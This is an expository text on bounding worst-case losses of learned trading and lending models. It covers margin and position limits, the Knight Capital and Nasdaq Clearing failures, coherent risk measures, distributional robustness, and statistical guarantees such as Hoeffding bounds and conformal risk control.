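The largest loss is $18.7m, so that is the margin. The index position accounts for $10m of it and the option for $8.7m. If the firm had bought the put instead of selling it, the two positions would partly cancel out and the margin would be $2.0m. The clearing house can calculate the margin from the firm's positions without knowing why the firm's model selected them.

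The margin covers only the moves in the grid. If the index fell by 20% and volatility doubled, the firm would lose about $38m, which is $19.3m more than its margin. A default fund, to which all members contribute, is meant to cover such shortfalls. Clearing houses that handle complex products or matter to several countries need enough resources to survive the failure of their two largest members in extreme but plausible conditions. If this firm had the largest shortfall and the next member's was $12m, those resources would have to total about $31m. If a third member failed on the same day with a shortfall of $8m, the losses would exceed those resources.

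### When a cap is a bound

The $20m one-day bound in the index example assumed that prices move by at most 20% and that the position limit counts all the firm's positions. If the limit ignores the put option, the firm appears to have a $100m position but can lose $38m. Five models with separate limits of $100m could together lose $100m in a day if they all took the same side. SEC staff similarly expect brokers that use several stand-alone control systems to coordinate them.

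The firm must also be able to close its positions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU trading venues to have mechanisms to manage volatility, which can include trading halts. A halt may calm a market, but it also prevents everyone from selling until trading resumes.

Even when everything works, the $20m applies afresh each day. A cumulative stop, which ends trading once total losses reach a set amount, keeps the daily losses from adding up without limit. But if the firm checks the total only at the end of each day, the bound is higher than the stop:

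Total loss < stop + largest position × largest daily move

With a $30m stop, the model could lose $29m, remain in business and lose another $20m the next day, for a total of $49m. To make $30m the real maximum, the firm has to shrink the permitted position as losses accumulate:

Permitted position = (loss budget − losses so far) ÷ largest daily move

At the start, the formula allows a position of $150m, so the ordinary $100m limit applies. After a $20m loss, the formula allows only $50m, on which a 20% move would cost the remaining $10m. After that, it allows no position. However bad the model's decisions are, the firm can't lose more than $30m, provided the index never moves by more than 20% in a day and the firm can cut its position before the next day's move.

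Checking losses continuously doesn't remove the need to assume a largest move. Suppose software sells a $100m index position as soon as the loss reaches $5m. If the index falls gradually, the firm loses about $5m. If the index is 4% below its starting level at Friday's close and 19% below it at Monday's open, the firm loses $19m, because nobody was trading at the prices in between.

### The limit that Knight Capital didn't enforce

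Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it was due to start using new code in the software that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). On that server, the new orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

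The server and others like it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up $3.5bn long in 80 stocks and $3.15bn short in 74 others, and lost more than $460m, about 7% of the combined positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss nearly bankrupted the firm.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a gross position limit of $2m. A 7% loss on $2m would have been about $140,000. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Staff were supposed to watch positions on a screen, but it didn't show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new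 code from the seven servers where it worked, but this activated the old function there too.

The Market Access Rule had been in force for a year, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. In that review, Knight mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. A check on the running total of small orders, like the one ESMA now expects, would probably have stopped the error within seconds. Knight's software was conventional, but the same check would have been missing if a learned model had sent too many orders.

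The type of limit also matters. A limit on Knight's net position would have counted only $350m of the $6.65bn, because its long and short positions largely offset each other. Knight's trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. An assumption about the largest price move therefore has to include the effect of the firm's own orders.

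### How a margin model failed at Nasdaq Clearing

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On 10 September 2018 it widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the margin model covered a change of about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Aas could not fully meet a demand for more margin, and the clearing house declared him in default the next morning.

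Nasdaq Clearing then invited four of the market's 166 members to bid for his portfolio. BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) explains that the sale left a loss of €114m beyond the collateral he had provided (a CCP, or central counterparty, is a clearing house). The clearing house's own capital covered the first €7m, and the other €107m came from a €166m default fund that belonged to members who had no part in the bet. Two such losses at once would have used up the fund and drawn on the further layers of capital behind it.

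The margin was too low partly because the model assumed the two prices would keep moving together and so, BIS reports, cut the margin on the combined position by 50%. If the Nordic and German sides each needed €100 of margin, Aas would have paid €100 in total instead of €200. He also paid nothing extra for holding a position so large that it would be expensive to sell. Some smaller traders with the same bet avoided big losses by closing their positions, according to Lincoln Daily News' *High stakes* (2018), but Aas could not sell his.

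The size of the price move may not explain the whole loss. The move was 39% larger than the model covered, so it could have caused the €114m shortfall alone only if Aas's margin was about €290m. Nobody has published the true figure. *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up* reported suspicions that the small auction had made the loss much larger. A quick sale to a few bidders can be very expensive. *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default* (Varma, 2018) repeats an account of a US electricity-market default in which the auction prices implied losses more than six times the portfolio's actual losses, and the clearing house abandoned the sale.

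Aas had stayed within the position limits set by Norway's regulator, and the size of his portfolio alone was not the problem. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a London clearing house closed out Lehman's interest-rate swaps, which had a face value of $9 trillion, using about a third of Lehman's margin. Lehman's positions were more balanced than Aas's and traded in a much larger market.

Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, later fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300m. Its *Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300* (2021) found that an incorrect calculation had made the clearing house's margin demands too small, and that the clearing house had required too little financial and operational capacity from members. The margin requirement, a control outside the trader's judgement, therefore relied on a model with its own errors. The default fund still worked,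 in that the clearing house survived and everyone else's trades stood. But the other members had to refill the fund within days or face default themselves, according to Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power*.

### What hard limits cost

A hard limit is attractive for learned models because it stays the same when the firm retrains them. A supervisor can test a block on orders above $1m by sending it an order for $2m, which is much easier than judging whether a neural network will behave well in a crash. A firm could even prove that the code that checks the limit is correct.

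The main drawback of simple limits is that they treat very different positions alike. Suppose a firm buys $100m of one index fund and sells short $100m of another that tracks almost the same shares. A gross limit counts this as $200m and may block a sensible hedge, although the firm has little to lose if the market falls. A net limit counts it as zero, although the firm loses money if the two funds move apart. The net limit is more dangerous when a model searches for profitable trades, because it allows unlimited amounts of any trade whose two sides appear to cancel out. It makes sense to use both limits for such a model and accept that the gross limit will sometimes prevent good trades.

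Limits can also force firms to sell when prices are falling. If the clearing house in the earlier example widened its grid from 10% to 20% after a volatile week, the firm's margin would roughly double to $38m. The firm would have to find about $19m quickly or close positions, much as UK pension funds had to sell government bonds in 2022. The formula that shrinks a position after losses has the same effect. In October 1987 many investors used a similar strategy called portfolio insurance, and their selling added to the crash. A rule that protects one firm can therefore increase the largest price move that other firms have to plan for.

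A cap on trading losses doesn't prevent other harms. Knight's trades gave some other investors worse prices, and a smaller version of the error could have done the same within the firm's limits. A trading model can manipulate a thinly traded share with small orders, which is why RTS 6 requires separate surveillance for manipulation. A bank that caps its total loans at $1bn can't lose more than that on them, but the cap doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects. For AI agents, the lists of permitted actions that the OCC describes can prevent some of these harms if software enforces the lists.

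## How can a worst-case loss be defined when the model is learned?

A hard limit bounds the worst-case loss, at $20m a day in the index example, even if nothing is known about the model. A bound that uses knowledge of the model can be much smaller, but defining it requires specifying exactly what may vary: the model's inputs, the market, the training data, or all of these.

Much of the mathematics rests on a 1999 theorem that any risk measure obeying four fairly natural rules equals the largest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. Expected shortfall (ES), stress scenarios and absolute bounds all have this form and differ only in the set. Deciding how large the set should be is harder, and data can only partly settle it.

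### Four worst cases for one model

Let θ stand for a model's trained parameters, *x* for the input it receives and *y* for what the market then does. In the index example, *y* is the day's return and *f*(θ, *x*) is the position in dollars. The loss is:

L(θ, *x*, *y*) = −*f*(θ, *x*) × *y*

The simplest definition of worst-case loss keeps θ fixed and takes the largest loss over all permitted inputs and outcomes. Suppose the firm establishes that its trained network always takes a position between $40m short and $60m long. With index moves of up to 20%, the worst loss is $12m instead of $20m. The $12m figure applies only to this version of the network.

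A worst case over probability distributions is the largest value of the expected loss, E_P[L(θ, *X*, *Y*)], as the distribution *P* of inputs and outcomes ranges over a stated set. A lender usually cares more about this figure than about the worst loss on a single loan, because lenders routinely see one default among 10,000 loans but not a change in the whole population of borrowers.

Training adds another worst case, because θ is itself the result of a calculation:

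θ = *A*(*D*, *s*)

Here *A* is the training algorithm, *D* is the data and *s* is the random starting point. Suppose the firm trains its network 50 times with different starting points. The largest position any version takes is $85m and the worst loss is $17m, but a 51st version might take a $100m position. To get a bound, the firm has to cover every data set and starting point in a stated set, such as all data sets that differ from the real one in at most ten prices.

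Another way to define the set is by how well the models fit the training data. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, start from every model that gives the training data at least a fraction α (15%, for example) of the probability that the best-fitting model gives them. Searching every neural network that qualifies is infeasible, so they use an approximation based on the training examples most similar to the new case.

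The last worst case is over sequences, for a model that keeps learning. Each day's experience changes the parameters, and the firm adds up the losses:

θₜ₊₁ = *U*(θₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ), total loss = Σₜ L(θₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

Learning can make this worst case larger. Suppose the index moves by at most 5% a day and ends a five-day week within 10% of where it started. A fixed model that stays $100m long loses at most about $10m. A model that takes a $100m position each day in the direction of the previous day's move can lose $5m every day, or $25m in all, if the index alternately falls and rises by 5%.

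Responsibility for these worst cases is divided:

| Worst case over | Supervisor controls | Firm controls | Training method controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outcomes | Which market moves the firm must consider | Permitted inputs and position limits | The position taken for each input |
| Probability distributions | The risk measure and the stress period | The baseline distribution | How sharply losses change when conditions shift |
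| Training data and randomness | Whether a changed model needs approval | The data, the design and the choice among trained versions | How much the parameters depend on particular data |
| Sequences | The period over which losses count | How often the model learns, and any loss limit | The size of each update |

None of them controls the market. The supervisor can decide which price moves count in a test, but a larger move can still happen.

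A firm can also train a model to avoid bad outcomes rather than to make the most accurate forecasts, but this can change what the forecasts mean. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, one of two outcomes has a true probability of 20%. A forecaster that minimises only the part of its error above a threshold does best by stating about 39%. If that outcome were default, a reviewer who compared the forecasts with actual defaults would conclude that the model was badly wrong, even though the training had worked as intended.

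### Why risk measures and stress scenarios have the same form

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Let ρ(L) be the capital that a position with uncertain loss L requires.

- Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every outcome, it requires at least as much capital.
- Cash invariance: adding $1m of cash to a position reduces the requirement by $1m.
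- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles the requirement.
- Subadditivity: two positions together never require more than the sum of their separate requirements.

They called a measure with all four properties coherent. Their theorem states that, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, a measure is coherent if and only if there is a set 𝒫 of probability distributions for which:

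ρ(L) = largest value of E_P[L] over all *P* in 𝒫

One half of the proof is easy. The largest expected loss is subadditive because the distribution that is worst for two positions together can't give either position a higher expected loss than that position's own worst distribution does. The other properties follow from those of averages.

The other half uses geometry. A position is acceptable if it requires no capital. Under the axioms, the sum of two acceptable positions is acceptable, and so is any positive multiple of one. The acceptable positions therefore form a cone, and each flat side of the cone corresponds to a list of weights on the outcomes. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, so they become probabilities once they are scaled to add up to one.

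ES is coherent, and at the 97.5% level its set 𝒫 contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 40 times (1 ÷ 0.025) as likely as the baseline does. If the baseline is 1,000 equally likely days, the worst such distribution puts a probability of 4% on each of the 25 worst days and none on the rest. The expected loss is then the average of those 25 losses, which is the ordinary definition of ES.

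Value-at-risk (VaR) can violate subadditivity, meaning that the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose a bank makes two $10m loans that default independently, each with a 0.8% chance of losing everything. The 99% VaR of each loan is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one defaults is about 1.6%, so the VaR of the two together is $10m. The 97.5% expected shortfall (ES) is $3.2m for each loan and $6.4m for both. If a bank trains a model to maximise interest income under a VaR limit on each loan, training will favour loans whose chance of default is just under 1%, because they use none of the limit.

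A stress scenario also fits the theorem because it can be treated as a distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome. The largest loss over ten scenarios is therefore the largest expected loss over ten such distributions. This is why the clearing-house margin calculated earlier from a grid of index and volatility moves is coherent. Artzner and colleagues examined SPAN, a real system of this kind, and argued for "the universality of scenario-based methods".

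Wang and Ziegel (2018) studied measures that combine the two approaches. Their Max-ES is the highest ES under several distributions. If an index has a daily standard deviation of 1% in calm markets and 2.5% in a crisis, the Max-ES of a $100m position is the crisis figure of about $5.8m. Basel similarly requires banks to use the worst 12 months for their current portfolio.

For a firm that is $100m long, a change of set changes the answer as follows:

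| Set of distributions for the index return | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|
| One bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1% | $0 |
| The same curve, with no outcome made more than 40 times as likely | $2.34m |
| The same reweighting applied to two curves, with standard deviations of 1% and 2.5% | $5.8m |
| A certain fall of 10% | $10m |
| Every distribution of returns within 20% | $20m |

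By the theorem, a disagreement about risk measures is therefore a disagreement about which distributions to guard against. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, note that the theory is also closely linked to theories of choice under uncertainty. In one of these, a cautious person who doesn't know the true probabilities judges each choice by its worst expected result over a set of possible probability distributions.

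Positive homogeneity is the most questionable axiom. A position twice as large can be more than twice as risky, because selling it quickly pushes the price down further. Einar Aas's electricity bet at Nasdaq Clearing was dangerous partly because he could not sell it. Later work on convex risk measures drops positive homogeneity and weakens the rule on combining positions.

### Maximum loss and disagreement between models

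In a 1997 doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, Gerold Studer developed a measure called maximum loss. The firm defines a region of plausible market moves and finds the largest loss within it. For several risk factors that follow a joint bell curve, a natural region contains every combination of moves within *k* standard deviations of the centre, after allowing for correlations. If losses rise in proportion to each move, then:

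Maximum loss = *k* × standard deviation of the portfolio's loss

This calculation inverts the earlier reverse stress test. The bank in that example has losses with a standard deviation of about $4.3bn, so the $10bn loss that would make it fail is the maximum loss within about 2.3 standard deviations.

When the region is defined by the share of outcomes it contains, adding unrelated risk factors can raise the maximum loss. If the index is the only risk factor, a region that contains 99% of outcomes extends 2.58 standard deviations from the centre, and the maximum loss on a $100m index position is $2.58m. If the firm adds nine unrelated factors, the region has to extend 4.82 standard deviations to contain 99% of outcomes, and the maximum loss on the same position rises to $4.82m.

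A firm may also be unsure about the model that turns market moves into losses. In 2006 Rama Cont proposed a way to measure uncertainty in pricing models, using several models that all reproduce the observed prices of traded options. The firm uses each model to price a contract that doesn't trade, then takes the gap between the highest and lowest prices. If the prices range from $4.0m to $5.5m, the gap is $1.5m. A bank could apply the same method to neural networks that fit the traded prices equally well. A large gap would be good evidence that the observed prices don't determine the contract's value, but a small gap would be weaker evidence of safety, because all the networks might share the same mistake.

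*Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) proposes related measures for a chosen model within a class of alternatives. One of them, the absolute measure, is the proportion by which the worst model's risk figure exceeds the chosen model's. The 99% VaR of the index position is $2.33m with a bell curve and $2.65m with the fatter-tailed Student t distribution used earlier, so if the bell curve is the chosen model and the t distribution is the only alternative, the measure is 14%. If the class includes every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the worst VaR is $√99m, or about $9.95m, and the measure rises to about 330%, even though the chosen model and its past performance are unchanged.

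### Relative entropy makes bad outcomes likelier

A list of alternative models covers only the errors that somebody has thought of. The firm can instead start from its best estimate and include every distribution close enough to it. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, and Glasserman and Xu (2014) measured closeness with relative entropy. For a baseline density *p*₀ and an alternative *p*, it is:

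D(*p* ‖ *p*₀) = E_p[ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀)]

Breuer and Csiszár measure model risk by the largest expected loss over all distributions whose relative entropy from the baseline is at most η. Relative entropy is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as data from one become easier to tell from data from the other. Expected shortfall (ES) is also a worst case over a set of distributions, but they point out that this set includes some that could hardly have produced the same historical data as the baseline.

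The worst distribution usually comes from multiplying the baseline probability of each loss L by a factor proportional to e^(*a*L). Larger losses become likelier, and a larger *a* strengthens the effect. If losses follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the reweighted distribution is the same curve moved to a mean of *a*σ². Its relative entropy from the baseline is *a*²σ² ÷ 2. Setting that equal to η gives:

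Worst expected loss = σ × √(2η)

For a $100m position in the index, σ is $1m. The worst expected loss is $1m when η is 0.5 and $2m when η is 2. These are averages, so the loss on a single day can be much larger. Under the distribution that gives the $2m average, the loss exceeds $4.33m on one day in a hundred.

Glasserman and Xu showed how to calculate such worst cases by simulation. A firm that has already simulated 100,000 days under its baseline can reuse them, giving larger weights to the days with larger losses. Xu develops the same method in the dissertation *Financial Portfolio Risk Management*, where it requires almost no extra computation. The firm can also inspect the worst distribution to find the kind of error that would hurt it most, such as underestimating the chance that two assets fall together.

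Xu also applied the idea to trading rules for commodity futures, re-estimating the model on six-month windows of past data and testing the rules on later data. The robust rules, designed for the worst distribution near the baseline, traded less aggressively on the model's signals and did better than the ordinary rules. This suggests that guarding against model error can improve average results, but the evidence comes from one group of assets and doesn't show that the set of distributions considered included the true one.

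The simple formula depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Breuer and Csiszár prove that if the tail of the loss distribution is too heavy, the worst expected loss is infinite for any η above zero. The Student t distribution in the index example has such a tail. Capping daily moves at 20% makes the worst case finite, but its value then depends on the cap. Xu used a different measure of distance for heavy-tailed distributions.

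Relative entropy has another weakness that matters more for learned models. The distributions in the set can change the probabilities of outcomes that are possible under the baseline, but they can't add new outcomes. Suppose a firm's baseline gives equal probability to each of the past 250 daily returns, and the worst was a fall of 3%. When η reaches ln 250, or about 5.5, the worst distribution puts all its probability on that fall, and a $100m long position has an expected loss of $3m. Raising η further doesn't increase the loss. The set excludes a 10% fall because the data contain none, so the method misses the kind of distribution shift that the firm most needs to consider.

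A firm can also penalize distance instead of capping it. It looks for the distribution with the largest expected loss after subtracting a penalty of λ for each unit of relative entropy. For a normal distribution, the result is σ²/(2λ). If λ is $0.5m, a $100m index position requires $1m and a $200m position requires $4m. This measure is convex but not coherent. Because it grows faster than the position, it suits positions that are hard to sell.

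*Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) extends the relative-entropy method to losses that depend on the whole path of prices. The extended method suits a model that learns as it trades, but it requires a baseline for the entire path, and the number of ways a path can go wrong grows quickly with its length.

### Transport distance moves the outcomes themselves

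Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, used a distance that can compare the baseline with distributions containing outcomes the baseline lacks. The transport distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. An average shift of 0.02 in the index return could mean that every day's return is two percentage points lower, or that one day in ten changes from no move to a 20% fall. Either would cost a firm with a $100m long position in the index an average of $2m a day.

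Finding the worst distribution seems to require a search over infinitely many candidates. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the answer equals a minimum over a single number λ:

Worst expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of {λδ + E₀[max over *z*′ of (L(*z*′) − λ × distance(*z*, *z*′))]}

Here *z* is a combination of input and return, *z*′ is where it might move, E₀ is the average under the baseline and δ is the permitted shift. One can think of λ as a price for each unit of movement. If the loss never changes by more than *K* per unit of distance, then at a price of *K* no movement is worth its cost. Setting λ equal to *K* gives a simple bound:

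Worst expected loss ≤ baseline expected loss + *K* × δ

Suppose the index model has one input, scaled from 0 to 1, and returns stay within ±20%. The distance is the absolute change in the input plus the absolute change in the return. The permitted shift is 0.02, and the baseline expected loss is zero. Each unit of change in the return changes the loss by at most $100m, the size of the position. A change in the input affects the loss by changing the position, so each unit changes the loss by at most the model's slope multiplied by 20%. *K* is the larger of these two limits.

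If the position changes by at most $500m per unit of input, both figures are $100m and the bound is $2m. If it changes by up to $5,000m per unit, *K* is $1,000m and the bound is $20m, no better than the position limit. At that slope, the model could switch from fully long to fully short when the input moves by 0.04. The firm therefore needs a reliable figure for the network's slope, which it can't get by trying a few inputs.

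The slope bound can be pessimistic because it combines the steepest slope with the largest return. The steep model can lose $20m on average, but only in cases such as a baseline where the index moves by 20% every day. If returns follow a normal distribution with a 1% standard deviation, the full formula gives no more than about $2.03m, because reversing the position matters little on days when the index barely moves. A supervisor who trusts the volatility estimate can accept the lower figure, but the 20% range alone supports only the $20m bound.

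Small shifts in outcomes can change probabilities much more than averages. To find a worst-case probability, the method moves outcomes from just outside a bad event into it. Under the bell curve, a firm that is $100m long loses more than $3m on about 0.13% of days. If returns may shift by an average of 0.05 percentage points, the worst distribution moves days with falls of between 1.6% and 3% to just past 3%. The probability of losing $3m or more rises to about 5%, while the expected loss rises by at most $0.05m. VaR depends on such a probability, so small shifts can undermine a good estimate of VaR more than a good estimate of the average loss.

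Transport distance can also give a useless answer. Blanchet and Murthy show that a large enough shift moves all the probability to the worst outcome. In the index example, a shift of about 0.2 gives a worst-case loss of the full $20m. If the loss can grow faster than the distance, the worst case is infinite. An example is a contract whose loss depends on the square of the price move, if the firm measures distance by the size of the move and sets no maximum.

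The distance depends on how the firm weights changes in the input against changes in the return. In the example, moving the input by 1% of its range adds as much distance as changing the return by one percentage point, though the two changes need not be equally plausible in the market. If the input were a volatility measure that often jumps by half its range, the firm should give input changes much less weight, which would raise the bound.

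### Choosing the size of the set

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody has to choose the size of the set. Breuer and Csiszár write that their radius "has to be chosen by hand". A firm that wants a worst expected loss of $1m for the index position can choose an η of 0.5, and one that prefers $2m can choose 2. Because the calculation that follows is exact, the result may look more certain than it is.

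The usual reply is that ordinary risk figures also involve a choice of radius. Using a single distribution means setting the radius to zero, which is hard to defend when the distribution came from limited data. This is a good argument against relying on one distribution, but it doesn't help a supervisor choose between $1m and $2m.

A more useful reply is to report the worst loss for many radii. If a firm can afford an average loss of $3m on the index position, it can withstand any distribution with relative entropy of up to 4.5 from the baseline. A supervisor can compare this maximum radius across firms, or across successive versions of one model, without first agreeing on the right radius. But a capital rule has to produce one number, so somebody still has to choose a radius for it.

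Data can inform part of the choice. The method of Löhr and colleagues sets the radius of a relative-entropy set for each prediction:

Radius = ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ amount of similar training data

Suppose 20 of 1,000 similar borrowers defaulted. The best estimate of the default rate is 2%, and with α at 15%, the highest plausible rate is about 3%. If two of 100 had defaulted instead, the best estimate would be the same, but the highest plausible rate would be about 6%. The set of plausible rates is wider where the model has less data, which is what a lender would want. The firm still chooses α and decides which borrowers count as similar.

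This approach handles a shortage of data better than it handles changes in the world. An applicant unlike anyone in the training data gets a wide range. But if borrowers who look familiar start to default more often because the economy has changed, the range stays narrow and the true rate may be outside it. No amount of data from before the change can show how large the change will be, so the objection seems right on this point.

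Past crises can at least help decide how large the set should be. Suppose a supervisor wants the set to include a market with daily volatility of 2.5%, when the baseline has 1%. That requires η of about 1.7 in relative entropy or a transport shift of about 0.012. For the index position with a slope of at most $500m per unit of input, the worst expected losses are then about $1.8m under relative entropy and $1.2m under transport distance. Both sets include the crisis market but differ in the other distributions they include, so choosing the type of distance still requires judgement.

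Another approach is to fix what the firm knows and vary only what it doesn't. *Bounding Wrong Way Risk in CVA Calculation* applies this to the risk that a trading partner defaults just when it owes the most. Suppose a partner has a 2% chance of default. In 10% of cases it would owe $100m, and in the rest $5m. If default and the amount owed are independent, the expected loss is $0.29m. If the partner defaults only when it owes $100m, the expected loss is $2m, the most that any relationship between the two can produce. This bound needs no radius. The paper notes that it can be overly pessimistic and offers a version that limits the relative entropy from a baseline, which again requires a radius.

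A Bayesian would object to looking only at the worst case. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) explains that the worst-case approach aims to capture the risk from every scenario without necessarily considering how probable each one is. Suppose nine out of ten models give an ES of $2.34m and the tenth gives $8m. The worst case is $8m, while the equally weighted average is $2.9m. Averaging makes sense if the firm has good reasons for its weights, but it seldom has them for a rare crisis. Averaging then replaces a judgement about how large the set of models should be with a judgement about how to weight them.

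The judgement is easier to accept if the firm doesn't make it alone. A bank gains from a small set just as it gains from a low VaR, and the evidence that weakened banks under-reported their risk suggests that some would take advantage. It makes more sense for the supervisor to choose a standard, such as a past crisis that the set must include, before the firm calculates its result. The firm can do the calculation because it knows its positions and model better than the supervisor does.

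Publishing the set of scenarios can lead firms to take risks just outside it. If the set contains only index moves of up to 20%, a firm can sell options that lose money only when the index falls by more than 25% without changing its worst-case loss. A model trained to maximise profit under such a bound would tend to sell many of them. Replacing the set's fixed limit with a penalty for distance from the baseline distribution would reduce the problem, provided the baseline gives some probability to falls of more than 25%.

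## How much can past data guarantee about a learned model's losses?

A firm that doesn't want to choose an uncertainty set by judgement can try to get a bound from data. Statistical guarantees hold with a stated confidence, such as 99%. They require only a record of what the model did and the resulting losses, not knowledge of how the model works, so the same formula works for a ten-parameter regression and a large neural network.

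Guarantees based on past data work best for average losses under similar conditions. They are much weaker for rare losses, which take decades to measure, and for crises, when conditions change. Some methods don't assume that the future resembles the past, but they guarantee far less.

### Bounding the average loss

The simplest guarantee uses held-out data, meaning days that the firm did not use to fit or choose the model. In the index example, the position limit and the assumption of moves within 20% cap the daily loss at $20m. If gains count as zero, each day's loss lies between $0 and $20m. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, states that if the days are independent and come from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

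True average loss ≤ observed average loss + *B* × √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2*n*)

Here *B* is the largest possible daily loss, *n* is the number of days and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 250 days and 99% confidence, the margin is about $1.92m. A full position loses about $0.40m a day on average when daily volatility is 1% and gains count as zero. A firm that observed this average could therefore guarantee only that the true average is below $2.32m.

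The margin is large because a year of data can miss a rare, large loss. A model that loses $20m on one day in a hundred has an 8% chance of going 250 days without such a loss. The margin shrinks slowly as data is added, and cutting it to $0.2m would take about 23,000 days of data, or 92 years.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, point out that such bounds depend on the range of the losses but not on their variance, so they can be too cautious. A standard alternative that uses the measured variance would cut the margin in this example to about $1.1m.

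Choosing among models increases the margin surprisingly little. If a firm tests 100 models on the same 250 days and picks the best, the margin rises from $1.92m to $2.71m, provided the firm fixed all 100 before looking at the data from those days. If it keeps adding models after seeing the results, the data no longer count as held out.

Retraining is harder to deal with. A form of the inequality for sequences gives the same $1.92m margin even if the model changes every day and the days are not independent. But it bounds the average expected loss of the versions the firm used on those 250 days, so it doesn't cover the version the firm will use on day 251.

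### Rare losses take decades to measure

Supervisors usually care less about the average loss than about the worst days. Suppose a firm wants to certify that its loss passes some threshold on at most one day in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent days without a breach would be 0.999^*n*. For 99% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 1%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603 days

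That is about 18 years without a breach. If one breach occurs, the firm needs 6,636 days in total, or more than 26 years. After only one year without a breach, a perfect result in the Basel backtest, the firm can certify only that breaches happen on fewer than about one day in 55.

Few learned models will run unchanged for 18 years, and replaying a new model on old data is rarely a fair test because its developers usually know when the big crashes happened. The firm can also assume a shape for the tail of the loss distribution and extrapolate from moderate losses to extreme ones. This needs much less data, but the guarantee depends on an assumption that moderate losses can't fully test.

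Even an 18-year record would leave the size of a breach unknown, as VaR does.

### Tuning a model to a loss target

Instead of measuring a finished model's loss, a firm can adjust the model until its loss meets a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a short algorithm for this:

1. Choose a loss that can't exceed *B*, and a setting λ that makes the model more cautious. Raising λ must never increase the loss.
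2. Run the model on *n* calibration days that played no part in fitting it, and calculate the average loss at each value of λ.
3. Pick the smallest λ for which *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) × average loss + *B* ÷ (*n* + 1) is no more than the target α.
4. Use that λ on the next day.

In the index example, λ could be the fraction by which the firm cuts every position. Suppose the average loss at full size is $0.40m and the target is $0.30m. With unlimited data, the firm could keep 75% of each position. With 250 calibration days, the term *B* ÷ (*n* + 1) adds about $0.08m, so the firm can keep only 55%. With 1,000 days, it can keep 70%.

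The proof relies on the extra term, which covers the possibility that the next day brings the largest possible loss. Whatever happens, the average loss over all *n* + 1 days at the chosen setting is therefore at most α. The proof also assumes that the calibration days and the next day are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next day is then no more likely to be the worst of the group than any other, and its expected loss is at most α.

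The $0.08m is far smaller than Hoeffding's $1.92m because the guarantee is weaker. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new case. If many firms followed the procedure, their average loss would meet the target, but a firm with a lucky calibration year would choose too large a position and exceed the target. A supervisor who wants a guarantee about a particular firm needs one with a stated confidence level, which requires more data.

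The algorithm can also produce a VaR forecast. If the "loss" is defined as 1 on a day with an exception and 0 otherwise, the algorithm becomes an older method called conformal prediction. To get a 99% VaR from 250 days, the firm subtracts the model's forecast from each day's actual loss and adds the second-largest difference to the next forecast. With fewer than 99 days, the method gives no finite figure.

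*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) warns that an ordinary two-sided interval for returns guarantees only the total rate of misses, not the rate on each side. A 98% interval could miss on 2% of days, all of them large losses, so a bank that used its lower end as a 99% VaR could have twice the intended number of exceptions.

### When more caution can increase the loss

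Some settings don't reduce losses steadily. If λ is the size of a hedge, the first $50m might reduce the loss from a falling market, while the next $100m might create a loss in a rising one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that in such cases their algorithm can miss its target by almost the full range of the loss. When there are many settings to try, one may look safe on the calibration data by luck.

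Aldirawi and colleagues calculate how much this can cost. For *m* possible settings and independent days from one distribution, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most:

*B* × √(ln(2*m*) ÷ 2*n*) + *B* ÷ (2 × √(2*n* × ln(2*m*)))

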